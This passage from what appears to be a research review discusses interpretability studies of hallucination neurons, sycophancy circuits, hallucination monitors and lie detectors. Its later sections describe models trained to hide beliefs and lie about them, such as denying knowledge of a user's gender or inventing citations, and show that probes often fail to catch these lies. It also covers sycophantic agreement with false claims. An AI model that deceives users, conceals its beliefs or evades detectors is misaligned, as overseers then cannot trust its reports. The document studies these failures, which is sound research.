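Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and found that detection still worked. In Gemma, between four and nine neurons gave AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, which is based on Natural Questions. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower.

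They then edited the neurons and measured accuracy on 500 questions, with five random seeds.

| Accuracy (%) | H-neurons zeroed | Unedited | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Zeroing the supposed hallucination neurons (H-neurons) made both Gemma and MedGemma slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues describe this as a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their evidence is weak because their significance test compares the edited model with the unedited one, not with the random edit. In Gemma, the random edit alone produced more than half of the drop. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by more than zeroing the H-neurons lowered it.

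The drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more false answers, because the scoring counted explicit refusals as incorrect. If H-neurons drive compliance, zeroing them might turn some guesses into refusals, which would lower accuracy only where the guess had been right. Counting refusals separately would show whether this happened.

More importantly, the classifier's choice of neurons depended partly on chance. Of the 22 H-neurons across the three datasets in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small variations in the data determine which one it keeps. Refitting on resampled data confirmed that the selection varies, with an average overlap between two fits (neurons in both divided by neurons in either) of 0.45 to 0.69. With a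 different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the H-neurons ranked among the top neurons.

The sets also changed with the dataset. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The datasets seem to share a signal, but it can be read from many different sets of neurons.

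### Why the neurons that predict errors are hard to use

Redundancy among neurons makes hallucination easy to detect but hard to reduce by editing individual neurons. Suppose 300 neurons carry roughly the same signal and later layers add up their outputs. A probe needs to read only a few of them, because each one carries most of the information in the others. But zeroing nine of them removes only 3% of the total.

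Two other studies found this kind of redundancy. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons by how much their average contribution differed between true and false answers. With several thousand neurons per probe, random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models (for example, 0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral 7B). Ranking helped mainly in very small sets. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found the same in four models answering medical questions. Selected neurons had an advantage mostly in sets of fewer than about 50, and none by about 300. Steering the selected neurons did not work meaningfully better than steering random ones.

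In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran the most direct test of whether H-neurons cause errors. They set the neurons' activations to zero in three models and measured the error rate on 200 questions in each of six domains. The error rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and tripling the activations changed it by even less.

Vaddi and Vaddi also found that classifiers barely transferred, with an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Cavus and colleagues did see transfer, perhaps because their three datasets all ask for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code. Errors on those tasks are arguably not hallucinations. Some transfers were much worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. In one model, a classifier trained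 on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, so an edit based on it might increase errors there.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) selects whole groups of neurons for one narrow kind of error, invented references, in Qwen2.5-32B. The method replaces the L1 penalty with elastic net, which tends to keep correlated neurons together, and keeps only neurons that are selected repeatedly across refits. It selects neurons separately for authors, titles, venues, years and identifiers, because probes trained on one field performed close to chance on the others. Suppressing the selected neurons made the references more accurate, amplifying them made the references worse, and ablating random neurons did not improve them. This is the best evidence so far that neuron edits can reduce hallucination, but it covers one model and one very structured task.

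### Damage and improvement

Other researchers have looked for neurons that support true answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, gave models TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false option and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each option. Their method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation from a baseline value $z'$ to its actual value $z$ and adds up the effect on the option's probability $f$ along the way:

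$$\text{Attr} = (z - z') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(z' + s(z - z')\right)}{\partial z}\, ds$$

A truth neuron is one that consistently contributes more to the true option than to the false one. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA after zeroing these neurons.

| | Unedited (%) | Random neurons zeroed (%) | Truth neurons zeroed (%) | Truth neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 35 |
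| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 37 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 181 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 75 |

Editing random neurons made almost no difference, so the truth neurons clearly matter for this test, though it is less clear that they represent truth. After the edit, four of the six models scored within a point of 50%, the score for guessing. The same would happen if the edit had damaged their ability to compare two options or name a letter. In OLMo 2 7B, zeroing the neurons cut accuracy on the four-option exam MMLU from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to guessing, but barely changed accuracy on two-option TriviaQA questions (60.1% to 59.5%). Damage to the model's handling of four options would explain that pattern better than a loss of truthfulness. Li, Cao and colleagues also tuned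 the selection threshold by hand for each model, because a loose threshold included neurons whose removal impaired instruction-following.

Even if the neurons do represent truth, the experiment doesn't show that adjusting them could make a model more truthful. Zeroing their activations lowered accuracy, but doubling them could either raise or lower it. In the replication of H-neurons, both zeroing and doubling lowered accuracy.

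Multiplying a neuron's activation by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by $\alpha$, and training has already adjusted those weights to reduce the model's errors. Small changes to the activation should therefore bring little improvement on whatever training rewarded. There is more room for improvement where training rewarded something other than accuracy, such as guessing or agreeing with the user. Consistent with this, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B, and the share of false premises that the model corrected rose from 49% to 63% on 200 TruthfulQA prompts.

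The components whose removal does the most damage may also differ from the ones worth editing. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both in models that answer questions about images. Zeroing the components that ground answers in the image reduced accuracy to chance. Turning down a separate set of components cut hallucination by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The 40% cut was from 5% to 3%, so the absolute gain can be small.

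An ablation that does no damage is just as hard to interpret, because redundant components can compensate for one another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching any one of the redundant components can flip a decision even though ablating any one of them does not.

### Editing SAE latents in multiple-choice questions

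SAE latents might be better targets than neurons because each is supposed to represent one thing. The audit of known-entity latents gave little support for this, but it covered only two latents. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested many more in Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on eight multiple-choice datasets. Latents at the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

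Many latents predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. The audit therefore used several prompt templates and option orders for each question, and excluded latents that tracked these features or the topic too closely. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed all the filters. The final 55 were among the best predictors of errors, and most also pointed strongly towards or away from the correct answer in the model's output.

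Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one latent at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured how much each edit changed the margin between the correct letter's score and the highest score of any wrong letter, and compared the results with edits to random latents active on the same kind of text.

| Where the edit was made | Latents | Edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
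|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question and options | Random | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

In the question and options, editing the selected latents moved the margin further than editing random ones and corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058%. But the edits also made one more correct answer wrong than they fixed, so there was no net gain. At the last token, where latents had predicted errors fairly well, editing the selected latents moved the margin less than editing random ones. It would also not be easy to keep only the helpful edits, because the direction of the effect was unstable when the prompt template or the order of the options changed.

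Each edit changed a single latent in a small model, so editing many together might do more. But larger shifts alone didn't help. The audit also tested latents chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a hallucination detector. Editing these moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about eleven times as far as editing the selected latents at the same token, yet 3,650 edits corrected five answers and made nine correct ones wrong. Of the latents this detector relied on, 95.5% failed the audit's filter for prompt format, option order and topic.

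## Attention heads that register a user's false claim

If a user writes "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?" and the model says yes, its answer is sycophantic. This could have two causes. The model may have failed to detect the error, in which case it needs better knowledge. Or its activations may register that the claim is false while later computation produces agreement anyway, in which case there is a truth signal to read or strengthen. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation. The evidence for such a signal is fairly good, but the paper's best-known edit makes sycophancy worse.

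### Ranking heads on two tasks

Pandey took 400 questions from TriviaQA and used half of them for each of two tasks. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the true/false task, the model labels a statement that no user has endorsed. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output changes when the stated answer is wrong instead of right:

$$w_{l,h} = \left\lVert W_O^{(l,h)}\left(\bar{v}^{+}_{l,h} - \bar{v}^{-}_{l,h}\right) \right\rVert$$

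Here $\bar{v}^{+}$ is the average output of head $h$ in layer $l$ on prompts with wrong answers, $\bar{v}^{-}$ is its average output on prompts with right answers, and $W_O$ maps both into the residual stream. This gives one ranking of the heads per task. Because the tasks have no questions in common, a head can't rank highly on both just by responding to particular names.

Pandey then compared the top $K$ heads in each ranking, where $K$ is the square root of the total number of heads $N$, rounded up. Two unrelated rankings would share about $K^2/N$ heads, or roughly one. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so $K$ is 15, and 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When the comparison task no longer involved correctness, Gemma's overlap fell from 13 heads to 5, so most of the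 overlap is specific to judging whether something is right.

This ranking measures how much a head writes, not whether later layers use it. Pandey therefore also ranked heads by activation patching in three smaller models. By this method, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than chance predicts, but it is a much smaller overlap than the 21 of 32 that the first method found in the same model.

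Pandey traced the connections with path patching, which replaces only the signal that one head sends to another head or to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other. Correlations were similar in Microsoft's Phi-4, and on prompts that instruct the model to lie. The same connections therefore seem to matter in each task, although a few very strong ones could account for much of the correlation.

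### Zeroing the shared heads

When Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero, the model's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on true/false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Accuracy should have fallen if the heads held the model's knowledge. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference rather than knowledge. Zeroing random heads with equally large output weights shifted the balance between agreeing and disagreeing less than a sixth as far, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the effect.

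However, the edit may simply have made the model agree with nearly everything, which would have raised its sycophancy rate in the same way. Pandey gives no figure for how often the edited model agreed with *correct* claims.

One version of this edit did lower sycophancy. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B cut its agreement with false claims from 100% to 39%. But the model scored 50% on true/false statements both before and after the edit, no better than guessing, so the edit may only have reduced a general tendency to say yes.

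Pandey also removed whole directions from the residual stream. Removing the true/false direction lowered sycophancy by 14% in Mistral-7B. After extra training against sycophancy, the same edit lowered it by 22% in Mistral and 42% in Gemma-2-2B. These percentages are apparently relative to the existing level, and Mistral had little sycophancy left after the training. The reductions are also hard to reconcile with Pandey's account, in which removing a signal that the claim is false should make the model agree more. Removing the sycophancy direction did increase agreement, from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. Strengthening the error signal would be the natural fix, but Pandey reports no sycophancy rates for that edit.

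### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Weakening the influence of the user's claim may work better. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly until a user states a wrong answer. The user's opinion reaches the last token around layer 12, before the model starts retrieving an answer at layer 17. A few early attention heads carry the opinion. Replacing the output of four of them with values from a run without the opinion cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%.

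A repair that requires running the question without the user's opinion isn't practical, because the system could simply use the answer from that run. Zeroing a single opinion head, which needs no second run, raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy without pressure by at most 6.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), Sun, Kong and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in multiple-choice questions that come with a persuasive but false passage. A few middle-layer heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage redirects their attention. A small learned correction to these heads raised accuracy on these questions by 12 to 41 points in four models. Without the persuasive passage, the corrected models kept at least 95% of their original decisions.

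Users and documents are often right, which is a problem for edits like these. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed 1,000 weights that support sycophancy in each of two open models. Sycophancy fell and general test scores barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Commercial models show the same tradeoff without any editing. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%.

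### Post-training lowers sycophancy and leaves the circuit

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, so comparing them shows what post-training changes. Pandey also trained two smaller models to be less sycophantic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. The 1,000 training examples included both correct and false user claims so that the models wouldn't learn to disagree with everything.

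| | Sycophancy | Measure of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads: 57 → 51 of 72 |
| Mistral-7B, before → after DPO | 28% → 2% | Probe transfer (AUROC): 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before → after DPO | 52% → 28% | Probe transfer (AUROC): 0.674 → 0.648 |

Probe transfer measures how well a probe trained on the sycophancy task detects false statements in the true/false task. It hardly changed, even though sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma. Gemma's starting sycophancy rate was 28% in the zeroing experiment and 52% in this one, so these rates depend on the questions.

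Pandey concludes that post-training masks the circuit without removing it. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement with false claims by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. That implies final rates of about 49.5% and 30.5%, so more than half of the original gap between the two models remained. The new training must therefore have changed something besides the use of this direction. The circuit's presence is also a poor guide to how often a model agrees with false claims. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, but the two models' head rankings still correlated at about 0.85.

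Post-training may still change how the signal is represented. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Pandey's Llama and DPO comparisons both start from already post-trained models, so they would not show an earlier change.

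Ordinary training looks like the better first choice for reducing sycophancy. It produced large reductions in all three cases in the table, while zeroing the shared heads made Gemma much worse. Editing could still be useful where retraining is impossible, but the opinion heads are a more promising target than the shared heads. The circuit's survival after training matters more for monitoring, since training doesn't seem to destroy the signal a monitor would read. It also means anyone with access to the weights could restore much of the sycophancy.

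### Removing a head and removing a direction

Pandey repeated the head ranking on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked near the top, far more than chance would predict. But the direction they wrote for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for facts, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. By comparison, the cosines between the directions for sycophancy and false statements were at least 0.43.

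An edit to a head therefore reaches different content from an edit to a direction. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, whether about facts, opinions or anything else, but leaves all other heads alone. Removing a direction $\hat{d}$, a vector of length 1, changes the residual stream to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

This deletes one kind of content, regardless of which component wrote it. If $\hat{d}$ is the factual direction, a vector along the opinion direction keeps at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.14^2}$, or 99%, of its length. In principle, an engineer could therefore edit how a model handles false claims without affecting how it handles matters of taste.

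Zeroing the heads shared by all three tasks had little effect on opinions. It lowered agreement by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, raised it slightly in Gemma-2-2B, and had no clear effect in two other models.

The separation between facts and opinions also doesn't hold in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the internal directions for giving in to users on facts and on opinions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B, so removing one in Gemma would remove most of the other. In Llama, steering with a separate vector for each kind of sycophancy reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

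### Whether the model knows

Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. But in the paper's title, Pandey claims that models "know" they are wrong, which needs a stricter test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a case only if the model answers correctly when no user opinion is present. Pandey describes no such filter. Gemma-2-2B was 69% accurate on true/false statements, about the score expected if it could judge 38% of them and guessed on the rest, so some of its agreement with users was probably due to ignorance.

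The head rankings also average over all the false claims, including those the model rejected, so they don't show that the signal was present when the model agreed. Pandey did compare the claims the model agreed with and those it rejected, layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups was widest before the final layer and then narrowed, which Pandey interprets as detection followed by an override. But the gap could also be wide if the model registered the error only when it went on to disagree.

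Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, read Llama-3.1-8B's preferred option at each layer and found that when the user had stated a wrong answer, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct one. This suggests that the model doesn't settle on the right answer and then drop it, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the opinion arrives before the answer. These results don't contradict Pandey, because a model could carry a signal that Sydney is wrong without having retrieved "Canberra", though saying that the model "knows" seems too strong.

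Earlier studies had found little overlap between truthfulness and sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found that the two shared only 32% of their top attention heads, and that their directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering along a truth direction made Gemma-3-4B more accurate but left its sycophancy rate unchanged. Steering along a sycophancy direction in Llama-3.2-3B cut the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, though a random direction also lowered it to 42.7%.

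Pandey attributes the disagreement with Genadi and colleagues to their prompt formats and says the new study used identical templates for both tasks, but its appendix gives a different template for each. A more likely explanation is that Genadi and colleagues studied models that back down when a user asks "are you sure?", while Pandey studied claims in the first message. Chen and colleagues found that only 4 of the top 10 heads were the same when the user objected without naming an alternative. The two behaviours also seem to arise at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt, whereas backing down after a bare objection mostly appeared in post-training.

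The weak probe transfer in Ying and colleagues' study needs another explanation, since their users also stated an answer at the start. Pandey suggests that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up features specific to one task. But Pandey's own probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, seems to have been trained that way too. The two studies also trained their probes to detect different things. Pandey's probe detected whether the user's claim was false, before the model had answered, while Ying and colleagues' probes had to detect whether the model's own answer was sycophantic. A model could represent the falsity of a user's claim much as it represents that of any other statement, but it could not represent its own sycophancy that way.

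A model that registers a user's error may still agree for some reason other than to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told four commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models were hiding their real judgment from the user, they should have given in less when only the grader would see the answer, but the audience made little difference. The models may instead be giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence.

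A truth signal also does not reliably show what a model "believes". *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that during role-play, the signal can reverse for questions about the conversation while staying roughly the same for general facts.

### Limits at 70 billion parameters

The case for a small circuit is weakest in the largest models. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average values changed sycophancy by 3.5 points (95% interval −10 to +17). In Llama-3.3-70B the change was 3 points. Pandey suggests that other heads compensate. This is plausible, but it would also mean that editing these heads has little practical use.

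Patching in values from prompts with correct claims closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, more than patching random heads did. Pandey calls the heads "causally sufficient" at this scale, but most of the effect must come from other components. Removing the sycophancy direction had a clearer effect, probably because the removal affects every component that writes along that direction. Tracing connections between heads took too much compute at 70 billion parameters, so Pandey measured only each head's direct effect on the output. The layer-by-layer comparison of Llama-3.1-70B also showed no peak before the final layer, so it gave no sign of detection followed by an override.

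## Monitors that read truth signals without editing them

Unlike an edit, a monitor doesn't have to improve the model's answer, only detect that it is probably wrong. The monitor is usually a probe that reads the activations as the model writes. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system can flag the claim for the user, withhold it or look it up. This can work even if the model doesn't rely on the signal, so the failed edits described so far don't count against monitoring. The main risks are false alarms and missed errors, and both are large.

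### Flagging invented names and dates

Long answers usually mix true and false details, so a single score for the whole answer isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that scores each token as the model generates it. The monitor is designed to detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have a clear start and end, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

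The training labels came from models' answers to thousands of prompts that ask for many specifics. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The labels are fairly noisy, which affects both the training and the scores below.

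The probe is a logistic classifier on the residual stream, about 95% of the way through the layers. It estimates the probability that each token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, since only the last digits may be wrong in a phrase like "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the model's weights.

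The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the sampling-based baseline, draws several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

| | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
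| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes do well even on HealthBench and MATH, which supplied no training data. Their advantage is less reliable on short answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of next-token predictions scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92, and Roy and colleagues also found that output confidence beat probes on that dataset. Probes probably have a greater advantage on long text because next-word predictions can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a choice between two phrasings.

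A probe built on one model could also check text written by another, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. An engineer could therefore use an open model to monitor a closed one. The signal apparently comes from how the monitoring model processes the text. Much of it can't be the writing model's internal uncertainty, because the probe works without access to that model's activations.

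The adapters change the model, which monitoring is partly meant to avoid. Obeso and colleagues reduced this effect by penalising changes in the model's output. With this penalty, the 8B model's output stayed almost unchanged and the monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

### Abstaining when the monitor fires

Obeso and colleagues then used the monitor to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B as it answered SimpleQA questions. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues call impractical.

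It also does worse than the simpler method of asking the model twice and abstaining if the answers disagree. On the same benchmark, that method removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, along with one in seven of its correct ones. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap is wide.

A monitor could also act before the model writes anything, for instance by sending a risky question to a search engine. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, take their reading at the last token of the prompt. In each layer they fit a probe to every attention head and keep the best one. If $L_l$ is the score from layer $l$, in log-odds, the prediction is the plain average over all $m$ layers:

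$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l$$

Fitting a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points, so the gain comes from reading every layer rather than from how they are combined. The method had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks.

This result is weaker than it sounds. In three of the four benchmarks, the model is asked whether a finished statement in the prompt is true, which tests how it reads someone else's sentence. Only TruthfulQA, with 6 of the 24 cases, tests whether the method predicts errors in the model's own answers. Users also can't tell which detail is wrong from a score computed before the answer.

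### How many alarms are false

On long answers, the best monitors from Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of hallucinated entities if one accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. Whether that is useful depends on how often the model hallucinates. Let $\pi$ be the share of entities that are false, $r$ the share of false ones the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

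$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, 1,000 entities give the following results:

| False entities | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 90 | 70 | 75% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% |

The same monitor gets less useful as the model improves. When a model is wrong 5% of the time, nearly three out of four alarms are false, so users would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

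Withholding the whole answer at the first alarm is even worse, because it would block most long answers that are entirely correct. If each correct entity has an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, an answer with 20 correct entities has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, chance of triggering at least one.

Looking up the flagged entities is a much better use of the monitor. In the 5% case the system would make 130 searches instead of 1,000 and still find 35 of the 50 errors, while 130 searches at random would find six or seven. (The true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 10%, given the noise in the labels.)

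### Confident errors

Some of the missed errors may be undetectable by any monitor of this kind. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

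The question is what the models had learned. Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model gives 97% to Sydney and 1% each to Canberra and two other cities, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Its consistency would be the same if Canberra had the 97%.

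On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This difference seems to depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training ones, and when Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the models' confidence went back to tracking consistency. A model can apparently learn how well it does on a familiar kind of question, but this doesn't help it much in judging how well it does on a new kind.

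The trained models were therefore far too confident on questions where they consistently chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from a model's internal state, because a model can learn a false belief from its training text and be as confident in it as in a true one.

Simhi and colleagues, on the other hand, found that probes caught confident errors almost as well as other errors. But the models they tested could answer the same questions correctly under another prompt, so the correct fact was available somewhere in the network. Both results could hold if monitors can catch confident errors only when the model also has the correct fact. This is still a guess, since Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions on fairly small models.

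### Lies and honest errors

Lie detectors use many of the same tools as hallucination monitors, but their results may not apply to hallucination. A lie detector can work by detecting a conflict between the model's statement and information the model has, and an honest error may involve no such conflict.

The largest recent evaluation of lie detectors comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. They tested four detectors:

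- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its answer.
- The Apollo probe, from earlier work, reads activations across the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- The last detector asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the replies.

The first test used trivia questions with system prompts that told or pressured the model to lie. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Cooney and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This filter is right for testing lie detection, but it removes nearly every error caused by missing knowledge, so a detector could score perfectly on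 this test and still miss most hallucinations.

The second test used 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Earlier work of this type often didn't establish whether the model held the belief it was supposed to be hiding, so Cooney and colleagues kept only responses where the belief showed in the written reasoning. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read that reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

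| | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this overstates its performance because the researchers had selected responses using the same written reasoning that the judge reads.

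Training explains only part of the drops. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again performed close to chance, so both seem to fail on this kind of secret however the model acquired it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop. The Apollo probe's threshold was also part of its problem. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat responses, and it was in the wrong place for this test. The ranking would be of little help to an operator, who has to choose a threshold before knowing which answers are lies.

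Another of the trained models invents citations in answers about AI safety and denies it. The lie detectors had to catch the denial, whereas Obeso and colleagues' monitor would look for the false citation itself. A lie detector can't catch a reference that a model invents because it can't recall a real one, if the model isn't hiding anything.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful as one of several auditing tools.

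### Probes that follow a persona

A truth probe may also track what the model is currently treating as true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings on these statements also shifted towards "true".

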